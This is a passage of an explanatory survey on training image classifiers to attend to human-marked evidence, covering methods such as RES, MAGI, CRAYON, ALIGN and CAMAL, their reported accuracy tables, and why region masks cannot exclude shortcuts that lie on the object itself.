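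Their loss uses a marking H that is 1 where the annotator marked something as relevant, −1 where the annotator marked it as irrelevant, and 0 elsewhere:

map loss = max(0, ‖B − H‖ − α) + distance(A, blurred H)

Both terms count only the marked cells, so the network isn't penalized for using a flower that nobody marked. B is the attribution map A converted to 1s and −1s at an adjustable threshold, and α is the amount of disagreement allowed without penalty. RES blurs H to soften its borders, using a fixed blur in one version and a learned blur in another.

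With 100 training photographs, the fixed version of RES raised accuracy at classifying people as men or women from 68.4% to 71.3%, and IoU with the human markings from 13.7% to 23.0%. Two simpler losses reached 70.0% and 69.3% accuracy. With 10 or 20 photographs, the simpler losses did worse than training on labels alone, while RES still helped.

Because RES ignores unmarked cells, its loss can't discourage a shortcut in the background if the annotator marks only the relevant parts. RES therefore depends on people marking irrelevant regions too.

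### Several annotators

Radiologists' outlines differ partly because some habitually draw larger ones than others. *MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tries to learn these habits. It gives each annotator a list of adjustable numbers. A generator network uses these numbers, the image and a combined marking to predict what that annotator would draw, so it can fill in markings for images the annotator never saw.

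Medical datasets often don't record who drew what. MAGI therefore pairs each real marking with the generated one it most resembles, using each generated marking at most once per image. The classifier then trains on

map loss = Σᵤ wᵤ · ‖Êᵤ − A‖

where Êᵤ is the generated marking for annotator u. The weights wᵤ add up to 1, and training adjusts them so that unreliable annotators can count for less.

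The researchers tested this on lung nodules and pancreatic tumours, after randomly moving the borders of the markings in or out.

| Training | Lung nodules, accuracy | Pancreas, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Regions that at least half the annotators marked | 67.4% | 88.8% |
| RES, fixed blur | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| MAGI | 69.0% | 90.0% |

MAGI's lead over RES is too small to mean much. Also, for a given map, the loss is lowest when all the weight goes to the annotator whose markings are closest to that map, who could be the most careful annotator or one who shares the network's mistake. Random changes to borders can't reveal this problem because they don't simulate experts who disagree about what counts as evidence.

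### Yes or no instead of a drawing

*Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) introduces CRAYON, a method that uses people's yes-or-no answers instead of asking them to draw. CRAYON starts from a trained network and shows each of its Grad-CAM maps to two people, with a question such as whether the highlight is mainly on the bird. The map counts as relevant if both say yes and irrelevant if both say no. CRAYON doesn't use maps that get mixed answers.

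Let A₀ be the original map and A the map during further training, both scaled to a maximum of 1. The added loss is

- Σ A · (1 − A₀) for a relevant map, which keeps the network looking where it looked before
- Σ A · A₀ for an irrelevant map, which pushes it to look somewhere else.

In a second version, people judge neurons instead. They see the image patches that most strongly activate each neuron in the next-to-last layer, and CRAYON removes the neurons that respond to irrelevant things.

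The researchers collected answers from 5,893 people. The table gives worst-group accuracy on two datasets. The first is a version of Waterbirds whose training set includes a few birds on the unusual background. The second is Biased CelebA, where the task is to detect a smile. In the CelebA training images, almost everyone with black hair smiles and almost no one with blond hair does.

| Training | Waterbirds | Biased CelebA |
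|---|---|---|
| Original network | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| 2017 gradient penalty, full masks | 54.0% | 42.2% |
| ActDiff, full masks | 64.6% | 41.3% |
| Boxes | 66.4% | 33.3% |
| CRAYON, maps | 72.3% | 83.3% |
| CRAYON, neurons | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| CRAYON, both | 76.0% | 84.4% |

Boxes barely helped on the faces because a rectangle around the eyes and mouth also includes the cheeks, where the hair that served as the shortcut often falls. The energy loss was robust to enlarged boxes on ordinary photographs, but this doesn't help when the extra area contains the shortcut.

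The comparison on faces is somewhat unfair to the mask methods, because CelebA has no outlines and Lee and colleagues generated masks around the eyes and mouth. The CRAYON annotators also answered a different question, which was whether they could tell from the highlighted parts if the person was smiling. They were judging whether those parts were sufficient evidence, which a mask can't record.

On Waterbirds, CRAYON reached 69.7% with answers for only about 500 of the 4,795 training images. Most of the benefit came from the maps that people approved. Training on these alone gave 67.4%, compared with 46.6% for the rejected maps alone. CRAYON therefore works best when the network already uses the right evidence some of the time.

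### Masks from other networks

Software can also produce the masks. *Learning to Look* (2025) trains a network to match class activation maps to regions that a vision-language model associates with the label. *From Attribution to Action*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, instead proposes ALIGN, which trains a small second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker outputs a soft mask M for each image x and tries to bring

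p(class | x · M) − p(class | x · (1 − M))

as close to 1 as possible, so that the masked image keeps the answer and the rest of the image loses it. Further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier trains on the labels and on agreement between its Grad-CAM map and the mask, with another loss that keeps its answers and maps consistent when it sees blends of two images. The two networks take turns to update.

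The paper also reports training the classifier towards two other kinds of mask. One came from SAM, a general-purpose network that divides images into regions without being given the task. The other was the brightness of each pixel. The table gives accuracy on four collections of photographs.

| Target for the map | VOC 2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
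| SAM masks | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Pixel brightness | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| ALIGN's learned masks | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

The paper describes the SAM masks as an improvement over having no target, but accuracy fell on all four collections, by as much as 2.7 points on LabelMe. This supports the paper's broader warning that poor masks can do harm. The gains also call for caution, because brightness, which carries no information about what matters, did as well as the learned masks on VOC 2007.

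When trained on one image collection and tested on another, ALIGN had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 pairings. It reached 96.6% on Caltech101 after training on LabelMe, compared with 91.9% for the next best method. After training on SUN09, however, it reached 65.8% on Caltech101, compared with 83.2% for another method.

A learned mask can't supply the outside knowledge that justified using masks. In the two-input example, keeping only the background preserves the background-only network's answer and removing it destroys that answer, so the mask (0,1) gives the masker a perfect difference of 1. The classifier then learns to match its map to the shortcut it already uses. For f, which needs only one of the two inputs, the masker has to cover both to reach 1, so the mask again includes the background.

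### Better masks without better answers

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, tested how much the quality of the mask matters. Their loss is the average value of the Grad-CAM map outside the object's outline minus the average inside it:

total loss = label loss + λ · (average outside − average inside)

They also found a way to produce the maps with much less computation during training. Adding up the scores of all images in a batch and backpropagating once gives the same maps as backpropagating separately for each image, because each score depends only on its own image's features.

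One study trained six kinds of network on three datasets (breast ultrasound scans, pet breeds and flowers), for 18 combinations in all. It trained each combination towards the true outlines and, for comparison, towards rough regions derived from CLIP. The resulting attribution maps differed greatly. For a vision transformer on the pet photographs, IoU with the true outline was 80.2% after training on outlines and 3.2% after training on CLIP's regions. The outline-trained maps also did better on faithfulness tests, with a 39% lower deletion score and a 35% higher insertion score.

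Accuracy hardly reflected any of this. Networks trained on outlines were more accurate than those trained on CLIP's regions in only 9 of the 18 combinations. The outline-trained networks had higher average accuracy than networks trained on labels alone in 16 of the 18, so the added loss seems to help, but apparently not because it directs them to the right regions. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main gains are in the maps, with more modest gains in task performance. In four video-game environments, outlines improved agents' maps but didn't reliably improve their results.

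These datasets contain no known shortcut, so the study can't rule out that accurate outlines matter more when the background misleads.

### What a region can express

Fel and colleagues distinguish where people find important features from how people use those features to decide. A mask records only where the features are. It can still express the intended rule if all the shortcuts lie outside it and all the legitimate evidence lies inside.

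Suppose every sheep in the training photographs is white and every goat is brown. One network recognises the animals by shape, another by colour. Both use only evidence from inside the animal's outline, so both can have a perfect energy share and a loss of zero outside the mask. Adjusting the mask's borders or adding annotators will not distinguish them. Penalising the background could make things worse, because a network that can no longer use the grass may rely on colour instead if colour is easier to learn than shape.

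| Shortcut | Can a marked region exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Grass behind a cow | Yes, with an outline, though a box leaves some grass inside |
| Hair colour, when the task is to detect a smile | Yes, if the mask follows the mouth closely |
| A paint mark on a sheep's fleece | Only if someone notices it and cuts it out of the outline |
| The colour or texture of the whole animal | No |
| The direction of an X-ray, or a camera's tint | No, because it changes the whole image |

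This problem is smaller in tabular data, because marking a column such as "postcode" as irrelevant excludes a property, while an image mask can only exclude a region.

When the shortcut lies on the object itself, people have to identify the property they want the network to ignore. They can supply altered copies of the images, as CAIPI does, such as copies with the sheep in other colours. They can also judge neurons, as in the second version of CRAYON, but this works only if colour and shape activate different neurons. On the CelebA faces, this method removed 1,871 of the 2,048 neurons in the layer.
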